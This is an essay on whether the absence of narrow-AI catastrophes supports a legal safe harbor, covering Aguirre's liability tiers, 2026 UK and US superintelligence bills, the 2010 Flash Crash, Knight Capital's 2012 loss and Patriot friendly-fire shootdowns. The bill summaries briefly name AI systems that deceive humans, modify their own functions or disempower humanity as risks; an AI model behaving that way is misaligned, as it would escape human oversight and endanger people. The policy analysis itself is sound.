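# Does the absence of narrow-AI catastrophes so far support a legal safe harbor for narrow AI?

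## The proposed safe harbor for narrow AI and the argument from its record

A narrow AI system, however capable, works in one domain or does one kind of task. Chess programs, trading algorithms and the software that steers driverless cars are all narrow. General-purpose systems, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, handle many kinds of task, including some their developers never trained them for. People who want the law to restrict advanced AI mostly have general systems in mind, and some of them would regulate narrow ones less strictly. They would do this through a safe harbor, a rule that exempts anyone who meets its conditions from stricter legal requirements.

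One argument for such a safe harbor is that no narrow autonomous system has caused a catastrophe so far. Autonomous systems, which act without a person approving each action, have traded shares, intercepted missiles and adjusted the controls of airliners for decades. The strength of the argument depends on why the harm stayed as small as it did, and on whether those reasons will still hold for narrow systems far more capable than those used until now.

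### Aguirre's three properties

The physicist Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) sorts AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. He considers a system strongly autonomous if it can carry out many-step tasks, or take complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight. Driverless cars and financial trading bots meet this test, but GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, does not. A general system has a wide scope, succeeds at tasks it was not specifically trained for, and has a real ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 is general in this sense, unlike a driverless car. Intelligence means matching human experts at whatever the system does best, so AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program that predicts protein shapes, counts as highly intelligent although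 it does little else.

Aguirre thinks the most acute risks come from systems that are strong in all three, and he would reserve the harshest liability for them. Kinds of liability differ in what an injured person has to prove. If a driverless car hits a pedestrian, fault-based liability requires the pedestrian to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care, for example that the manufacturer skipped a test or ignored a known defect. Under strict liability, the pedestrian only has to show that the car caused the injury, and the manufacturer is liable even if it was careful. American law already imposes strict liability for some unusually dangerous things, and Aguirre cites explosives, gasoline, radioactive waste and wild animals as precedents.

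He would add to that list the creation and operation of any AI system strong in all three properties. Liability would also be joint and several, so all the companies responsible for a system would owe the victim and would settle their shares among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the most egregious cases. He would not require victims to prove the companies' fault, because nobody fully understands how these systems work and many firms may have a hand in each one. A plaintiff who has to prove whose carelessness caused the damage may spend years on a suit that ends in a fine too small to matter to the company.

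A system that lacks one of the properties falls under ordinary liability, which in the United States is mostly fault-based. Aguirre gives the example of a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow. It would remain subject to the considerable regulation that already applies to it, but not to the enhanced liability. An autonomous general assistant of modest ability would also be exempt from the enhanced liability, as would a highly intelligent general system that can hardly act on its own.

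To claim the safe harbor for narrowness, a developer must prepare a safety case, a documented argument with evidence, and get it approved by an agency or an accredited auditor. Approval does not give the developer immunity, since a victim can still sue for negligence. Some strict liability would probably survive too, because ordinary law already imposes it in some areas. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a UK taskforce on AI and English private law concluded that businesses might be liable for AI harm regardless of fault, for instance under product liability rules.

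Aguirre would also regulate narrow systems directly, in tiers. For a system strong in only one property, he proposes no conditions on training and perhaps a safety case before deployment, depending on the risk. The developer of a system strong in two would have to register with a national authority before training. Before deployment, the developer would need approval of a safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, plus independent audits in which testers try to break the system. A superhuman narrow system, one that outperforms the best people in its domain, falls into this stricter tier if it is also autonomous. In the web version of *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, he warns that systems with two of the properties will take major efforts to manage. He adds that being a tool means only that a system isn't inherently unsafe, not that it is inherently safe,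 and compares such a system to a chainsaw as opposed to a pet tiger.

The developer does escape liability for harm that reasonable care would not have prevented. Strict and fault-based liability give much the same result when someone was careless, but they differ over failures that a careful firm did not foresee. For those failures, the safe harbor moves the loss from the developer to the victim.

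### Two bills that draw the line elsewhere

Legislators in London and Washington introduced bills against superintelligence in September 2026, and neither bill follows Aguirre's scheme.

ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented it to the UK parliament on 8 September as a private member's bill, which very rarely becomes law. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not support the bill but was exploring narrower measures on national security risks. More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. The government replied that a ban is not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

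ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can neutralize or circumvent the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Out-Law quotes almost the same wording from the bill as introduced. The draft also lists "precursor skills": cyberattack, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology. A system has one of these skills if it can exercise it without a person meaningfully directing the steps that matter, no matter how many other things the system can do. Anyone who intentionally does work designed to materially improve one of these skills would face up to life in prison.

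Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives two alternative definitions of superintelligence from the bill text. The first covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, so a narrow system with that ability would also qualify. The bill would also pause work on systems whose training takes 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department has written rules for them.

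The bill also lists precursors, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Del Schlangen, in a critical piece for Reason in November, counted six such traits and pointed out that any one of them puts a system under the ban.

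Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. By November, Casar was talking about a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would apply only to AI that builds better AI.

None of the three schemes would apply its harshest provisions to a driverless car. They differ on a program that only breaks into computer networks, but does so without human help and better than any human hacker. On Aguirre's definitions it is autonomous and intelligent but not general, so its developer could seek the safe harbor and would face registration, a safety case and audits. Under ControlAI's draft it has a precursor skill, and improving it could be a crime. The Sanders-Casar bill would ban anyone from developing or possessing it, because hacking past restrictions is one of the six traits.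 The traits in both bills were chosen as signs that superintelligence is near, not as an assessment of narrow systems as such, but neither bill exempts a system for being narrow.

### The argument in four premises

Aguirre's own case for leniency rests largely on predictability. A top chess program may make moves that no human could foresee, he writes, but it will not generally do anything except play chess. The argument from the record adds evidence from experience. Reconstructed in full, it has four premises:

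1. Many narrow autonomous systems have been in use for a long time.
2. None of them has caused a catastrophe.
3. Their narrowness is what limited the harm.
4. Future narrow systems, superhuman ones included, will be alike in this respect.

From these it follows, supposedly, that the law can give narrow systems a safe harbor without much risk.

Premise 1 is about exposure, the amount of operation in which a failure could have occurred. Decades of use may include very little exposure. A weapon that is switched off most of the time adds few hours, and software that waits for a person to confirm every action adds none, because it isn't autonomous. It is also somewhat unclear which systems to count. ControlAI's draft requires an "AI system" to be able to adapt its behavior in ways its developers did not fully specify. Much of the older trading, aviation and malware code follows fixed rules and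 would not qualify.

The obvious way to challenge premise 2 is to find a counterexample. Whether one exists depends on how much harm counts as a catastrophe, and on whether small harms to many people count toward that amount.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is a causal claim. Suppose a trading program malfunctions for half an hour and the losses stay bearable. The losses may have been limited because the program could only trade. But the exchange may have had an automatic halt, staff may have noticed and shut the program down, the program may have controlled too little money to do worse, or the markets may have been calm that day. Only the first explanation attributes the limited losses to narrowness. Aguirre's account of predictability leaves room for the others, since he says that narrow AI has a predictable scope but can have unpredictable results, so a program confined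 to one task can still do that task disastrously.

Premise 4 is a forecast. A reader could accept that narrowness kept past failures small and still doubt that it will limit the failures of a system that works too fast, or at too high a level, for its supervisors to follow. The forecast also depends on the reference class, the group of past cases used to estimate the risk of a new one.

These objections are independent and lead to different remedies. A critic who accepts the first two premises but rejects the third will want the safe harbor to depend on whatever actually contained the harm, such as staff who can step in, rather than on narrowness. A critic who rejects only the fourth might keep the safe harbor for today's systems but withhold it from superhuman ones.

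The safe harbor could still be justified if the argument from the record fails. Aguirre wants it mainly as an incentive to steer companies away from systems with all three properties. For that purpose, narrow systems only have to be safer than those systems, which is a much weaker claim than the record is supposed to support.

### How much harm makes a catastrophe

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, provides a usable lower threshold. It defines catastrophic risk as covering death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The statute applies only to the most heavily trained general-purpose models and to certain kinds of event, such as expert help in making a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A faulty autopilot could never trigger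 it, so only its numbers are useful for the argument from the record. Those numbers are a legislative choice, and SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, set the damage figure at $500 million.

The Sanders-Casar bill sets a far higher bar, the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary, gives overthrowing the US government as one form of this. Aguirre has harm on this scale in mind when he writes that tool AI poses risks people can govern, not existential threats to civilization. A wide range of harm lies between this bar and the lower one. Roll Call reported that Sanders spoke of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, whose death tolls differ by orders of magnitude.

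Premise 2 can fail at one of these levels and hold at another. It is hard to defend under SB 53's thresholds. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, each killed more than 150 people after an automated flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down. The NotPetya malware did billions of dollars of damage in 2017. Someone defending the premise would have to argue that neither the flight-control function nor NotPetya was a narrow autonomous system, or that neither really caused the harm.

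If only civilization-level catastrophes count, premise 2 is true, but it is equally true of general-purpose AI, since no chatbot or AI agent has destroyed or disempowered humanity. By that standard, the narrow record differs only in its length. Liability law deals mostly with harm far below either threshold for catastrophe. A defender of the safe harbor who adopts the higher threshold to keep premise 2 true cannot then use the same record to show that narrow systems seldom cause the kind of damage people sue over.

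## Automated trading: the 2010 Flash Crash and the 2012 Knight Capital loss

Trading programs, which place orders in fractions of a second, are among the oldest narrow autonomous systems in wide use. Two of their failures left unusually detailed records. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. On 1 August 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital mistakenly sent orders for 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither failure did lasting damage to the wider economy, and the records make it possible to check whether narrowness was the reason.

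### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Investors who own many shares sometimes sell E-Minis as insurance, because the sale earns money if the index falls. Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company, wanted such insurance that afternoon, when investors were already nervous about events in Europe. It set out to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion.

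The official account of what followed is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share markets, wrote it together and released their findings that September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the core of the report and adds an account-by-account analysis of that day's E-Mini trades.

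At 2:32 p.m. New York time, Waddell & Reed started an automated selling program. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across the whole market in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. Tying sales to volume is a common way to sell a large position without flooding the market, since the program slows down when trading is thin. But the method relies on heavy trading being a sign of many willing buyers.

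That afternoon, high-frequency traders were among the first buyers of the fund's contracts. These firms use programs that trade very rapidly and avoid holding large positions for long. They soon began reselling the contracts, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch, according to the official report, they traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than before. Volume rose because the same contracts kept changing hands, and the fund's program sold faster in response.

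The fall spread to shares through arbitrage. When E-Minis become cheap relative to the shares in the index, a trader can buy the futures, sell either the shares or SPY (a fund that tracks the index), and keep the difference. Many traders did this, which moved some of the selling pressure from the futures market to the share market. By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and standing orders to buy E-Minis had shrunk to under 1% of their level that morning. The Dow Jones Industrial Average lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes.

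At that moment, CME's software stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds, without any person deciding to stop it. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that this "stop logic" uses a price range that the exchange sets for each contract, six index points either way for the E-Mini. If a cascade of waiting orders would carry the price outside the range, the software stops matching buyers with sellers. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market then reopens with an auction like the one that starts each trading day.

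Prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and then rose. By 2:55 the E-Mini was back at its level from before the plunge, according to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016).

But the pause covered only the futures, and many individual shares kept falling. Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then traded at $39.51 a minute later. Some Apple shares sold for almost $100,000 each. Prices like these came from stub quotes, placeholder orders that trading firms left at absurd prices because they never expected anyone to trade on them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many came from ordinary customers, some of whom had standing orders to sell if a share fell below a certain price.

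After the market closed, staff of the exchanges and of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, agreed to cancel those trades. They let many other trades at bad prices stand, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Investors whose shares had sold for half of what they were worth ten minutes earlier took the loss, because the price had not fallen far enough to meet the 60% threshold for cancellation.

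### The dispute over the cause

CME Group, which owns the exchange, contested the fund's role the day after the report came out. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts made up 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume, and that the fund sold more than half of them while the market was already rising again. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales. CME had an interest in defending its market and a customer, but its figures come from its own trading records and weaken the claim that one seller caused the crash.

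The official account could still be right. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the firms acting as go-betweens in the E-Mini, including high-frequency traders, never held more than 6,000 contracts between them. The fund's sale of 75,000 was more than ten times what they were willing to hold. The fund could have used up their capacity early on and done little of the selling in the last few minutes, when others were selling and hardly any buyers were left. But all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the official report drew on an early version of their paper, so the paper and the report are not independent.

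Five years later the US government named another suspect in the crash, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London. He had practiced spoofing, which is placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead other traders. Fortune (2016) reported that on the day of the crash he used a modified program to place about $200 million of sell orders, more than a fifth of all orders in the period, and changed them thousands of times before canceling them. When a judge gave him a year of home detention in January 2020, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported only that his trades may have contributed to the crash.

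Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They examined all the orders in the E-Mini market, millisecond by millisecond, not just the completed trades. Sarao's orders were priced far from the current price, and the researchers found that order imbalances at that distance had little or no relation to later price movements. Their results favor the official explanation that the crash resulted from a large, clumsily executed sale in an unsettled market. They concede that they cannot rule Sarao out, since other firms' programs might have been reacting to his orders, and nobody outside those firms knows how the programs worked.

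Two further studies address why the sale did so much damage. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, compared the price falls in five crashes with those a general model of trading predicts for sales of that size. The 2010 fall was larger than predicted, which suggests to them that the speed of the selling made it worse. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash*, a third paper with that title, offer evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down. When that happens, a seller of E-Minis has to rely on buyers in that market and cannot draw on those in the much larger share market.

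On any of these accounts, the selling program did what its users had set it to do. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* notes that firms make many similar trades every year without trouble. The argument from the record relies on this sort of uneventful experience to defend narrow systems, but those sales did not show how such a program would behave on a day when buyers were scarce.

### Why prices came back

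CME credits its five-second pause with the recovery, because the pause gave traders time to enter new buy orders. The E-Mini stopped falling at the pause, which supports this explanation. But Aldrich and colleagues noticed that the public data feed changed at almost the same time. During the crash, the feed had been reporting SPY trades later and later without marking them as late. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label the trades as delayed, as the rules then required, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices on their screens, and returned once they knew which ones were stale. Aldrich and colleagues call this finding preliminary and allow that the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient for the recovery.

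People played a fairly small part during the crash. Nobody switched off the selling program, which ran until it had sold everything at 2:51. Many trading firms' systems shut down automatically when prices moved too far, and staff then had to decide whether it was safe to return, which affected how quickly buyers came back. Human judgment mattered most after the close, when exchange staff canceled the worst trades.

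The high-frequency traders had limited capital and were unwilling to hold much stock. This protected them from large losses, but it is also part of the reason prices fell so far. The fund's order was also limited in size, and a seller with ten times as many contracts would have kept selling into the recovery for much longer.

The selling program's narrowness explains little of the outcome. The program could sell only one type of contract, yet the disturbance spread to over 300 other securities because other narrow programs connected the markets. Most of the harm was reversible because a share trade is an entry in a ledger, which an exchange can cancel the same evening. Harm from an equally narrow program in another field may not be reversible.

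The losses that remained show how the safe harbor would affect victims. CME described the fund's orders as legitimate and consistent with market practice. An investor whose half-price sale was not canceled would have found it hard to show that anyone had been careless, and so would have gone uncompensated under fault-based liability.

### Knight Capital's missing server

The Knight Capital loss was much simpler, involving one firm and one faulty program. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges and other trading venues. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) calls the original orders parent orders and the smaller ones child orders.

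SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different place in the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, Power Peg would never stop sending orders.

In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for the New York Stock Exchange's new program for small investors. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and Knight's developers reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Starting on 27 July, a technician copied the new code to SMARS's eight servers in stages but missed one. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work.

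When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth read the same flag, started Power Peg and sent child orders continuously. From 212 customer orders, Knight ended up with over 4 million executed trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 for each order. It owned about $3.5 billion of shares it had never intended to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

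The firm had warnings. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Knight also had controls, but none of them worked here. One blocked orders at prices more than 9.5% from the market, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the opening, as these 212 had. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Its main risk monitor, PMON, depended entirely on people watching it. PMON gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to memorize them, and its figures lagged and became inaccurate under heavy trading. Senior staff noticed a large position building up at the opening but could not quickly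 tell where it came from, because the account also held positions from other sources.

Knight had no procedure for such an incident and left its technology team to find the fault while the router kept trading. The team reasonably suspected the new code, which had been introduced that day, and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made matters worse because the old Power Peg code was still on those servers, and incoming orders now triggered it there too. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the losses without anyone having to understand the bug. The SEC found that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to do that.

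The loss left Knight with less capital than regulators required. On 6 August, five days after the failure, a group of investors including the trading firm GETCO, the investment bank Jefferies and the asset manager Blackstone put in $400 million in exchange for securities convertible into a large majority of the company's shares. Knight's parent company and GETCO merged the following July. In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

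No automatic stop intervened during those 45 minutes. People ended the failure, but only after making it worse. Capital did not restrain the router beforehand and only absorbed the losses afterwards, first with Knight's own money and then with the investors'. Narrowness helped somewhat more than in 2010 by confining the harm to share trading, in line with Aguirre's point about predictable scope. But a system that only routes orders has no inherent limit on how many it sends.

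Most of the loss also fell on Knight, the firm that had been careless. Some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. The case is therefore a poor test of liability rules, which matter when one party's system harms somebody else.

### Loss as a rate multiplied by time

Knight's case suggests a rough way to estimate the damage from a runaway system:

loss ≈ rate of loss × time until someone or something stops it

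Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute. The losses for other stopping times assume the same rate. The five-second case assumes that trading stops five seconds after the failure begins. CME's pause lasted five seconds, but it came 13 minutes into the selling.

| Time until the stop | Unwanted positions | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | about $12 million | about $850,000 |
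| 45 minutes (actual) | about $6.65 billion | about $460 million |
| 3 hours | about $27 billion | about $1.8 billion |

At this rate, Knight's loss would have passed SB 53's $1 billion threshold after about 98 minutes. It stayed below the threshold because Knight's staff solved the problem in 45 minutes. Their first idea was wrong, so they might have taken twice as long.

The estimate is crude. The $10 million is an average, and the true rate must have changed when seven more servers started to malfunction. Knight also acquired its positions minute by minute but realized the loss on them, about 7% of their total value, only at the end. A larger position is harder to close without moving prices, so three hours might well have cost more than four times as much as 45 minutes. But Knight would probably have run out of money, or its trading partners would have cut it off, well before the three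 hours were up. Any losses after that would have fallen on other firms.

At Knight's average pace, the account with the $2 million limit would have exceeded it in under a second. If Knight had linked that limit to the router, the loss might have been smaller than a day's legal fees for the SEC case, although a limit that tight could also have interrupted trading on ordinary days.

Narrowness can lower the rate of loss by restricting what a system can damage. The rate also depends on how much money or equipment the system controls and how fast it acts, and a firm is likely to let a more capable program control more and act faster. How long the losses continue depends almost entirely on the people and safeguards around the system.

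### The rules that followed, and later disruptions

Regulators responded to the Flash Crash with automatic trading pauses for individual shares. From June 2010, trading in a large company's shares stopped for five minutes if the price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes, and the rule later covered nearly all listed shares. In 2013 the limit up-limit down system began to replace this rule. The new system prevents trades outside a band around the recent average price, and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. The SEC also approved a ban on stub quotes and clearer rules for canceling trades. CME had asked for similar measures in its response to the official report.

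Such pauses were already in force on the day of Knight's failure, but they didn't end it. A pause requires a sharp move in a single stock, and Knight's orders were spread over 154 stocks, most of which moved by less than 10% over the whole 45 minutes.

The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, applied to Knight more directly. It requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. A broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the rule took effect in 2011, so Knight had been subject to it for about a year by the time of its 2012 loss. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

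Knight's compliance staff had checked the firm against the rule and concluded that it passed. They had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Knight had also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not ask whether others could also send erroneous orders.

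The rules had mixed results in later disruptions. Kirilenko and colleagues point to sudden swings in US government bonds on 15 October 2014 and suggest that such events may be a normal feature of automated markets. The new pauses for shares did not apply to bonds. The pauses were severely tested on 24 August 2015, when share prices dropped steeply at the opening and SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. The bands kept most trades away from one-cent prices, but with so many shares and funds halted, arbitrageurs could not work out what the funds were worth, and some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held. Researchers still find enough very fast crashes to study them as a class, as in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025).

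A trading error in London also tested the controls that screen orders before they reach the market. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup, which was subject to British rules on such controls, meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. For the remaining $189 billion they only produced a pop-up with a long list of warnings, which the trader could dismiss without reading to the end. A program then began selling those shares. It was set to spread the sales over the rest of the day, which gave the trader time to notice the mistake and cancel the order after the program had sold $1.4 billion. European share prices fell briefly. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024, in part because no control had rejected the whole order.

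## Automated air defense: friendly aircraft shot down by Patriot and other systems

Air defense systems are narrow in the same sense as trading programs, but a missile strike can't be undone the way an exchange can cancel a bad trade. These systems track objects in the sky by radar, classify them as friendly or hostile, and fire at those classified as hostile. The US Army's Patriot system, in service since 1984, can do all of this without a person's approval. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

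### A clean record in 1991

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station for the crew and several launchers. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a psychologist who had worked with the system for more than 35 years, mostly for the Army, describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the software recommends a shot and a person has to authorize it. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it, so Patriot is strictly an autonomous system only in this mode.

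Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where there is far more traffic it could mistake for an enemy. Early studies by Hawley and his colleagues suggested that the software could not reliably handle ambiguous cases, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode.

This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews switched to automatic mode because Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to work through every step. Some crews reported close calls with friendly aircraft, but no Patriot shot one down. Hawley writes that the Army became complacent after the war, trusted automatic mode more than it should have, and reduced its crews' training and experience. He warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect.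 The Army had in effect accepted a small version of the argument from the record, based on one short war.

In the same war, a Patriot system failed to fire at a Scud after a timing error had built up in its computer, which had run too long without a restart. The Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) recounts that engineers already had a fix but had not given it priority because they didn't expect crews to leave the computer on for so long. A crew that hesitates to fire at a real missile risks a similar disaster.

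### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003. As the pilot began his descent, the plane's flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew's display showed a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them.

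The system then sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but it received no reply. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had probably lost power, a fault that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted codes, but the battery had not loaded them. The battery crew had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defense.

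The Patriot crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed. It also criticized the classification criteria for covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of only the threat from Iraq.

The inquiry lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a contributing factor. Here "autonomous" means that the battery had no link of its own to headquarters, because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, not that the software fired by itself. Scharre (2016) writes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode and that its operator accepted the wrong classification. The Tornado was therefore not shot down by an autonomous system as defined here, although the person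 who approved the shot relied almost entirely on the software.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any further shot. According to Hawley, they had crews put their launchers on standby but leave the software in automatic mode. The system could then select a target but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to his aircraft carrier from a mission over Iraq. Patriot radars operating close together had interfered with one another and produced a false ballistic missile track. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what followed, based on a summary by US Central Command. One battery reported a missile, and the command center also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery detected the track and concluded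 that the missile was heading for the battery. Each report made the other units more confident that the missile was real.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), by a television reporter who had spent part of the war with the battalion, gives more detail from unnamed Army sources. The display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at the battery itself. The crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or a plane, but the Patriots launched before anyone had checked. The crew had only seconds, and the exact number is unknown because none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

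Accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley writes that an officer at the command center gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the software was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. According to Central Command's summary, the command center ordered the launch. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 study that says an operator approved the system's recommendation without independently checking the information. If Hawley is right, an autonomous system killed White, and the precaution adopted after the first accident helped cause the second.

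About 100 miles to the south, another battery's radar showed the second F/A-18 in White's flight as a ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they had more time than the crew that shot White down and held their fire to study the flight data. The next day, 15 ballistic missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had shot White down. The battery had lost contact with the command center and was authorized to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

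Investigators mostly did not blame the crews. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command concluded the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. Central Command also saw no reason to discipline anyone over White's death. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at the command center, which Hawley considers unwarranted.

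In a civilian case under fault-based liability, the families would have had to look for earlier carelessness, and they might have found it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, noted that the encrypted IFF had performed badly in many training exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. According to an internal Army report that Riggs cites, a battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion, but the warning never reached Patriot units in Kuwait.

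### Two error rates from the same war

The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition sorties (flights by one aircraft) in 30 days of war. Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles in that time, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. They also engaged the two friendly aircraft, for a total of 11 engagements.

| Denominator | Friendly aircraft shot down | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly sorties | 2 of 41,000 | 1 in 20,500, or about 0.005% |
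| Patriot engagements | 2 of 11 | about 18% |

Ding gives a figure of 25%, or three incidents in 12 engagements. In his third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery's equipment with a missile. The table leaves this incident out because the Patriot did not fire.

The first rate is the chance that a pilot is shot down on a given flight. The second is the chance that a target Patriot has fired at is friendly. They differ so much because there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for each enemy missile, so even a tiny error rate per flight can lead Patriot to fire at almost as many friendly aircraft as enemy missiles.

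If Iraq had launched 900 ballistic missiles, and the Patriots had engaged all of them and made the same two mistakes, the rate of mistakes per sortie would be unchanged. But the share of engagements that were mistaken would fall from 18% to about 0.2%, without any improvement in the software. The 18% therefore describes Patriot in that war and would be a poor forecast for a war with heavy missile attacks.

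Sorties are also only a rough measure of exposure, because some of the 41,000 flights never came near a Patriot while others passed several. The Defense Science Board thought that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the error rate per observation even lower than the rate per sortie.

Even with the larger denominators, which defenders of narrow systems will naturally prefer, the error rate is high. An airline with 1,000 flights a day and an accident rate of 1 in 20,500 would lose a plane about every three weeks. The share of engagements that are mistaken is also more useful for deciding whether a system may fire without approval, because an engagement is what the person would be approving. When nearly one in five is a mistake, a check justifies considerable delay, though not so much that real missiles get through.

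### Accidents with other automated weapons
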